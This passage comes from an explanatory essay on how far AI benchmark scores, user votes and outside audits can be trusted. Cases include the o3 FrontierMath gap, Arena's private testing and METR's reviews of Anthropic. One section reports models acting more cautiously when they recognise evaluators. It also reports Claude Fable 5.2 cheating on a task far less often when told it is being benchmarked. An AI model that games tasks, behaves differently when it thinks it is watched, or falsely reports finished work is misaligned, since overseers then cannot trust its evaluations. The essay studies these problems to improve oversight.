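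OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains. The scores therefore correspond to about 45 and 29 correct answers. To see whether chance could explain the gap, assume that both tests measured the same underlying success rate:

shared success rate = (45 + 29) ÷ (180 + 290) = 15.7%

standard error of the gap = √(0.157 × 0.843 × (1/180 + 1/290)) = 3.5 percentage points

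The 15-point gap is more than four standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so something else must have differed between the two tests. There are four main possible explanations.

- The questions. Suppose Epoch's 290 problems included all of OpenAI's 180, and every problem that o3 solved for Epoch was among them. It would still have solved only 29 of the 180, or 16%, and would have failed all of the other 110. A harder set of questions can hardly explain the whole gap.
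- The computing budget. A model usually solves more problems if it can write more or try more often. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI had obtained the December score with "aggressive test-time compute".
- The model version. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had since changed o3 to make it cheaper and more useful in general. The ARC Prize Foundation tested both versions on its own reasoning problems, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released one did significantly worse.
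- The harness. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more powerful software around the model. The effect can be very large. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation measured 63% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness of its newest test and 99.9% with a more powerful one. OpenAI says that its harness for this test changed two settings.

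The budget and the model version probably explain most of the gap, because OpenAI's own staff confirmed that both differed. Measuring how much each contributed would require changing one at a time, but outsiders never had the December model. Both scores may be accurate, but the December one was a poor guide for customers, who could use only the model that scored 10%. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins observes that scientific work looks more decisively right or wrong to people further away from it, and people who read only a headline with two percentages are very far away.

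FrontierMath has since become too easy for the best models. OpenAI reported in its release post that GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%) in the corrected version of Tier 4. On 12 September 2026, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated.

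Small changes in the results can still move a score on such a short test. Forlini found that OpenAI had lowered the Tier 4 score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32 problems) and then raised it to 83% (34 problems), within about a day of the release.

### Reflection 70B and Google's chip placement

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the world's best open model. He reported that it scored 89.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 99.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Anyone could download the model, and within days Artificial Analysis found that it performed worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer had built it from.

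Shumer said the upload had gone wrong, which was plausible at first, and gave some testers access to a private copy. That copy did better, but testers could not see which model was answering them. Some suspected it was Anthropic's Claude, which Shumer's collaborator Sahil Chaudhary denied. In October Chaudhary published the model again with his test code and new scores. Most of the scores were close to the originals, but he had found a fault in the scoring code that had inflated the mathematics results, one of which fell from 79.7% to about 71%.

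The dispute over Google's chip-placement method has lasted much longer. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large components of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. They later published much of the code but kept Google's own chip designs confidential. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt some missing parts and tried the method on public designs. In 2023 it reported that older methods often did better, including simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s.

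Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not really tested their method. The team had skipped the pre-training, in which the system is trained on other chips. It had also used less computing power and, they said, stopped the training too early. But Google did not release a pre-trained model until September 2024, when *Nature* published an addendum to the original paper.

This dispute is very close to the experimenters' regress, because critics took the poor results as evidence against the method, while Google's researchers took them as evidence of a bad repeat. Google has used the system on several generations of its own chips, which is some evidence that it works, because a bad layout would cost the company money. But outsiders cannot see what Google's engineers would have achieved without it. The two sides had a better chance of settling the matter than the physicists did,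 because anyone can copy a program exactly, whereas nobody could copy Checkhov's touch with a thread. They could have agreed beforehand on the designs, the training and the result that would count against the method.

### How often developers' scores hold up

These three cases became famous because the results disagreed, so they can't show how often that happens. The best recent evidence comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI compared the scores that leading developers had published with those from its own standardized runs.

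In a later discussion of the same test, Epoch AI concluded that developers' scores match those from independent runs. The agreement is more impressive because nearly every group tests models differently. For example, one harness gives the model no general instructions, while another tells it that it is a helpful assistant and makes its word choice less random.

This is reassuring about developers' honesty on one simple test, where the grader only has to recognize a letter from A to D. The test also has only 198 questions. A model that answers 80% of them correctly has a 95% margin of error of about 5.6 points either way, so one comparison could easily miss an exaggeration of two or three points. An exaggeration of that size would be easier to detect if many developers made it.

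Scores are harder to match when a model uses tools or works through many steps. According to The Decoder, researchers warn that many small differences in setup can together produce scores far from those developers publish. The Decoder also mentions an earlier study in which OpenAI o1's programming scores varied widely with the surrounding software.

### Why few people repeat a test

Outsiders don't often repeat tests, even when they can download the model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on downloadable models and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Eight of the 40 reports reran the rival models under a single setup, while 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Readers may mistake a copied score for confirmation, though nobody has rerun the test.

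Sometimes nobody outside the company can obtain the model, as with the December version of o3. OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT's answers can differ slightly from those of the versions it tests. It told Forlini that one published score for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a reasoning level it does not sell.

In other cases the description has too little detail for others to repeat the test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions its internal hallucination test contained. The company changed GPT-6 Astra's error rate on this test from 4.2% to 2% and then back. Without the number of questions, readers cannot tell how many answers the change involved.

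Technical failures can make a repeat look worse than the original. When Epoch tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries each, and Epoch counted them as wrong. The model scored 10%, but would have scored 17% if it had solved all 21. A later run had no such trouble. Epoch was more careful with DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran through another company's service to protect the questions. It first checked that the model did as well on public tests there as on DeepSeek's own service. The electrical pulses in Weber's cylinders were the same kind of check, but Epoch had the advantage of already knowing the right result.

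The cost of repeating a test depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that one attempt by GPT-6 Astra at each of 68 open mathematical problems cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts to find out how much the outcome varied brought the total to more than $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three. A sceptic who could afford only one attempt at either of those two would probably have failed to reproduce the result, even though the original claim was true.

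Researchers also get little credit for repeating somebody else's test, especially if the result is the same. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling each score that only the developer has reported, to make missing repeats visible. A second label shows whether a score has more than one report. Its formula counts reports regardless of who wrote them, so a developer could earn the label by reporting the same score twice.

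Collins suggested that experimenters should publish how hard a result was to get. They might write that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. Anyone repeating the work would then know how long to persist before doubting the claim. Epoch did something similar for the five Erdős problems that Astra solved, listing how many attempts succeeded on each and what the successes cost.

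## How users' trials and votes become a shared opinion

Few users repeat a published test. When a new model comes out, they try it on a few familiar tasks, such as last week's spreadsheet or a stubborn bug, and decide whether they like it. These trials have one advantage over a company's demonstration, because the user picks the tasks and nobody has rehearsed them. But they are small, and after three successes in a row the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. They also have no comparison group. A user who finishes the spreadsheet in 40 minutes with the model doesn't know how long it would have taken without it, and redoing it without the model wouldn't be a fair comparison because the task is now familiar.

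### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that tests AI models, made the missing comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who helped maintain large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and improve. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

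Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each had taken.

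| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| The trial | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The trial is strong evidence against the 20% time saving the developers believed they had made, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

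The developers' forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well (the correlation with the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and the slowdown showed up in the hours they reported working. They were wrong only about the difference that AI made, which they could not observe on any single task.

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why it felt quicker. Less effort is also a benefit, so a developer who was wrong about the time could still have a good reason to keep the tool.

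The setting was hard for AI because the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned readers not to expect the same result on small new projects or with better models.

A user could copy METR's method with a list of tasks, a coin and a clock, but would learn little from a short trial. With 246 tasks, METR's margin of error was about 18 points either way. If a user's 20 tasks varied as much, the margin would be about three and a half times as wide, or 65 points, and the user could detect only a very large effect.

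### Later trials with better models

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

The trial had also become harder to run. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more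 in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more. The missing tasks were probably the ones AI helped with most, so the measured savings are more likely too low than too high.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. At the median, respondents claimed that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value. Both answers could be honest. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI nobody would have built it because it wasn't worth a week's work.

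METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

Other research on programming tools shows a similar pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies of perceived productivity were positive more often than studies that measured productivity objectively. But many studies that reported faster work also reported poor opinions of the AI, so users were not simply flattering the tools.

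By November 2026 METR was testing a design in which everyone used AI. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But this was a pilot on a single task, and it did not compare either model with unaided work.

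### Ranking models by blind votes

A randomized trial takes months, but a website can collect comparisons much faster by showing each user two answers at once. Chatbot Arena does this on a huge scale. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. Someone who admires a particular company therefore can't favor it unless they recognize its model's style.

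The site converts the votes into a rating for each model, using the same kind of formula as chess ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula predicts how often A wins when voters pick one of the two:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is 0.75, and 1/1.75 is 57%.

| Lead in points | Share of votes the higher-rated model should win |
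|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A program finds the ratings that make the votes cast most probable, a method called fitting a Bradley–Terry model. If model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the program rates A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It then predicts that A will win 76% of votes against C, even if no visitor has compared the two. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that one number can describe each model. If A is better at poems and C at spreadsheets, the result between them depends on what visitors ask for.

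The best models now have very similar scores. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4, and the tenth model had at least 1492. By the formula, the leader should win only about 52% of its votes against the tenth, so the ranking gives a customer little reason to prefer one to the other.

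Models with similar vote scores can also differ greatly in ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked twelfth, 18 points behind the leader, so it should win about 47% of votes between the two. But the entry based on Kimi K3 solved none of the ten mathematics problems in First Proof's third batch, while the best entry solved nine. Most visitors probably ask for things that any good model can do, and few could tell whether a long proof is correct.

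### Judges who become stricter

Users often complain that a model has got worse since they first tried it. Sometimes the company has changed the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined whether the users who judge models change too. It used 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed.

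For the same pair of models, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Newcomers were not the only cause, because the same voters also became stricter over time. However, the site identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The share also rose when Chen and colleagues looked only at easy English prompts, so harder questions are an unlikely explanation.

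Models improved so much in this period that an average one from August 2024 should have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Across the whole site, though, people rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%), so their standards had risen about as fast as the models had improved.

In 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model equally often from month to month. A ranking from side-by-side votes is therefore more trustworthy over time than a satisfaction score. This consistency also means that many users who say a model has got worse may be sincere but mistaken.

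### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Votes are evidence about a released model only if the voters tried the version that was released. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download. In the launch text, which Willison reproduces, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

After users asked questions, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then tested the ordinary version. *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports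 that this version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that a user's post put it in 32nd place.

The votes for the experimental version were genuine, and its score may have been accurate. Meta had called it "experimental", but a reader who missed that word would have attributed the score to the wrong model. The episode also suggested that a company could win votes by adjusting the style of its model's answers.

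Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred, and that Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most. Meta had tested 27 versions before one release. The public could not tell how many scores a company had withheld, just as it cannot tell how many attempts a company filmed before choosing the best one to show.

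The researchers and Arena's operators disagreed about how much this helps. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 tests and 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

A rough calculation explains most of the disagreement. The best of ten scores drawn from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. If 50 versions were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best would score about 14 points too high. A spread of 65 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters liked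 the versions. A company that tests several versions and releases the one voters liked best has had more chances than a rival with one version to find out what voters like, though it has not faked anything.

Both sides had a stake. Some of the researchers had entered their own model, Aya Expanse, and said, in a passage quoted by Willison, that they began asking questions because it seemed to appear in too few contests. The operators, defending their product, said that any company could test privately and that large ones simply had more models to submit. They also made some fair corrections. For example, the researchers' figure of 8.8% for the share of open models on the leaderboard left out downloadable models such as Llama. The operators put the share at 40.9%.

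Arena's current rules, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), partly address both problems. A company that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If it doesn't, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. When a company has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. That should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, though Arena doesn't state in the rules how many votes are enough.

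Companies may still test several versions in private, and Arena still gives them the conversations to use in improving their models. A company can therefore keep adjusting a model to voters' taste, as long as it releases the model it adjusted. This is a problem only if voters favor longer answers with more formatting rather than better answers.

### How a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

Arena's voters judge without seeing earlier votes, but most people choosing a model see what others have chosen, and following them is often sensible. Two papers from 1992 showed how a crowd of sensible people can still end up wrong: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

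Suppose customers choose one after another between models A and B. A is better, but customers start with no reason to prefer either. Each customer runs a private trial that points to the better model 70% of the time. They can see what earlier customers bought, but not how those customers' trials went. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own trial.

The first customer has only their own trial to go on and buys the product it favors. The second also follows their own trial, because if it contradicts the first customer's choice, the two cancel out. If both buy B, the third customer can infer that both trials favored B. Each trial has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so together they put the odds at 5.4 to 1 for B. If the third customer's own trial favors A, the odds are still 2.3 to 1 for B, so the third customer buys B whatever their own trial found.

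The fourth customer knows this, so they learn nothing from the third purchase. They face the same odds as the third customer and also buy B, as does everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade. A thousand people may own model B, but their choices reflect evidence from only two trials, like the testimony of witnesses who all repeat one source.

| First two trials | Probability | What happens next |
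|---|---|---|
| Both favor A | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone buys A |
| Both favor B | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone buys B |
| One favors each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | The next two customers start afresh |

Since a split only postpones the outcome, the crowd eventually settles on the worse model with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%. That is better than one customer's 30% chance of error. But if 101 customers shared their trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Almost all of the crowd's knowledge goes unused because customers can see each other's purchases but not each other's trial results.

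A cascade is also easy to break. Suppose everyone is buying B when somebody publishes a careful test whose result is ten times as probable if A is better than if B is. The odds move from 5.4 to 1 for B to about 1.8 to 1 for A. That is close enough for the next customer's own trial to decide which product they buy, so purchases begin to carry information again. This may be why opinion about a product can change suddenly after one careful review.

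The 15.5% figure is not a forecast for any actual market, because real customers don't choose one at a time in a fixed order or do these calculations, and they usually hear some of each other's reasons. The model does suggest that a recommendation is more useful when it lists the tasks, the failures and the time taken, which readers can combine with their own results. A post that says only "I switched to B" just shows them one more person's choice. The list is most useful if the user writes it before reading anyone else's.

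Blind voting prevents a cascade among the voters, but not among people who read the leaderboard. If a firm buys the top model because of its rank and then recommends it to others, the firm's recommendation adds no new evidence about the model.

### What users notice that formal tests miss

Users have some advantages over professional testers. Their new requests can work like a hidden test set. They also bring tasks that are hard to grade, whereas benchmarks may overrepresent tasks that are easy to grade, as METR points out in its survey report.

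The programming trial showed what a narrow grader can miss. Becker and colleagues reported that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write code that did the main job, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A program that checked only whether the code worked would have passed code that the project's maintainers would have sent back. The developers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had about their projects.

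Weeks of using a model can reveal more about it than a single vote can. The Decoder quoted a critic of the leaderboard who had found Claude 3.5 to be one of the strongest models for everyday work, even though it ranked much lower there at the time.

Arena has begun to ask its users about some of these things. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a new ranking covers whether a model does things nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or says it has finished a task when it hasn't. OpenAI's models did best in the preliminary results. Claude Fable came ninth, although a Fable model had led the general ranking a month earlier. Users can easily catch a false report of success by opening the file the model was supposed to write, but they are much less likely to notice a security hole in a program that runs well.

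## What outside evaluators can see, report and change

Users can judge a model only by using it after its release. An outside evaluator is an organization other than the developer that tests a system or checks the developer's tests. The developer may let the evaluator try a model before release or read internal files. Everyone else sees only the evaluator's report, and how much they can learn from it depends largely on terms the evaluator and the developer agreed on before testing began.

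### From the contract to the follow-up

METR, which ran the programming trials, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. METR describes the arrangements in some detail, so its reviews are a good guide to how such an evaluation works.

The evaluator and the developer first agree on what the evaluator will see and who decides what it may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of METR's review or veto it, though Anthropic did neither. For another review published 16 days later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text.

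A veto does not by itself make a favorable review less believable. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. A published approval is three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, with or without the veto, because a company would only veto bad reviews. Approval becomes weaker evidence if the company can secretly commission three reviews and publish whichever it likes. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, at least one of the three will approve 99.9% of safe systems and 66% of unsafe ones, so a published approval is only about 1.5 times as likely for a safe system. A company can remove this suspicion by announcing each evaluation when it begins. Readers can then also learn from a review that never appears, because in this example a bad verdict is seven times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one.

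The parties also have to agree on the scope, meaning which models and risks the evaluator will examine. A narrow scope can make an honest audit nearly useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered one section of a longer document and the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Readers cannot infer anything from this review about biological weapons or about models finished later.

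The evaluator's work need not involve testing a model. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on one internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had more material for its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

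The company usually sees a draft before publication. When METR reviewed a 2025 pilot report, METR and the company exchanged drafts and both revised their texts several times. This lets a company correct factual mistakes, but also argue for gentler wording, and readers of the final text cannot tell which happened.

An evaluator can solve this by publishing both versions of its review. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the report. In May 2026 METR released its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix explaining how they differed. METR got Anthropic to change its argument, which is less than getting it to change a model.

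### What a reader may conclude at each level of access

| What the evaluator can use | What a careful report can establish | What still depends on the company |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product performed on the evaluator's own tests | Whether the product stays the same, and whether the company has stronger models |
| An unreleased model | How that model behaved before release | Whether staff or customers will use the same version |
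| Internal records | Whether public claims match the company's own tests and incident reports | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff and internal tools | What the company's employees know and do, including things nobody offered to show | What the evaluator may publish, and how long it may stay |

Companies have begun to give outside evaluators more than the public interface. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This reasoning can show why a model failed. If the model stopped because it misunderstood the task, for example, the failure is poor evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability.

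An evaluator that relies on internal records can repeat the company's mistakes. If the staff never logged their failed runs, the evaluator will also overestimate the success rate, and its agreement with the company will be little evidence that the rate is right. Talking to staff helps, because someone may mention the failed runs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need people more than data. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his claim that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

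Better access, however, makes an evaluator's findings harder for readers to check. Anyone with an account can repeat a test of a public model, but not an evaluator's private conversation with an engineer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An embedded evaluator could therefore help readers by turning some of what it learns into tests that outsiders can run.

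Companies also have a security reason to limit access, because secrets shared with an evaluator can be stolen from the evaluator's computers. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

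### A speed-up of just under two

An evaluator with access to private documents can tell readers when a public statement gives the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

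The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company suspected that its estimate was too high. But a reader told only that the factor was below 2 might have imagined 1.3, which would cut a year's research to about nine months, whereas 1.97 would cut it to about six.

Readers got this correction only because Anthropic let METR publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

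METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but could not see the evidence. Readers can reasonably give METR's verdict some weight as a careful judgement, but less than they would give a calculation that others can check.

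### Models that recognize their testers

A model that behaves differently during an evaluation can mislead even an evaluator with full access. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically with people who seemed to work at AI companies. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *面对对齐研究者，Claude会心虚* (2026) reports that Claude became less confident when it recognized the user as an alignment researcher, someone who studies how to make AI systems behave as intended.

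A small average difference hardly matters for a mathematics score, but it could matter much more in a test for rare misconduct, because a slightly more cautious model might avoid the one act in a hundred that the test was meant to catch. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, so an evaluator can't simply exclude those runs.

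*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from an informal test in November. Given a task that it could finish by cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The test covered a single task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

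If those rates were right, an auditor who ran the task 20 times with the extra line would have a 23% chance (0.93²⁰) of seeing no cheating. Without the line, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.66²⁰). Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because of one line in the prompt.

Anthropic measures how often its models notice tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes its finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed. Without one, readers don't know whether to expect better or worse behavior in ordinary use.

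Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator with access to internal logs could test the model in invented situations to look for new problems, and use the logs to check whether it behaves as it did in the tests.

### What companies do with the findings

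An evaluator may find a real danger and still change nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues examined how often companies respond to evaluators' findings. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

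For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

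A company may have responded to a finding even if no response is documented. It might fix the problem in its next model without crediting the evaluator, or keep quiet because describing the fix would help attackers. It might already have known about the problem, or have been about to withdraw the model. Companies also had only a few months to respond to the latest findings before the study appeared.

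The study found that companies had documented responses to 25 of 179 findings, or 14%. It did not measure how many findings they acted on without documenting a response. Companies might have acted on 28% of the findings and documented half of their responses, or acted on 56% and documented a quarter. The study also could not establish that the documented measures worked.

A company's silence after a warning is stronger evidence of inaction if the company usually documents its responses. If it documents nine responses in ten, silence is ten times as likely when it has done nothing as when it has acted. If it documents only a quarter, silence is just 1.3 times as likely. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell whether companies that rarely explain their fixes are ignoring warnings. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded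 that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. Even requiring companies to answer each serious finding by a fixed date would help readers, since an explanation of why a company disagrees is more informative than no answer.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors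 who sometimes work inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors followed.

In his essay, he admits that in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Under his terms, evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

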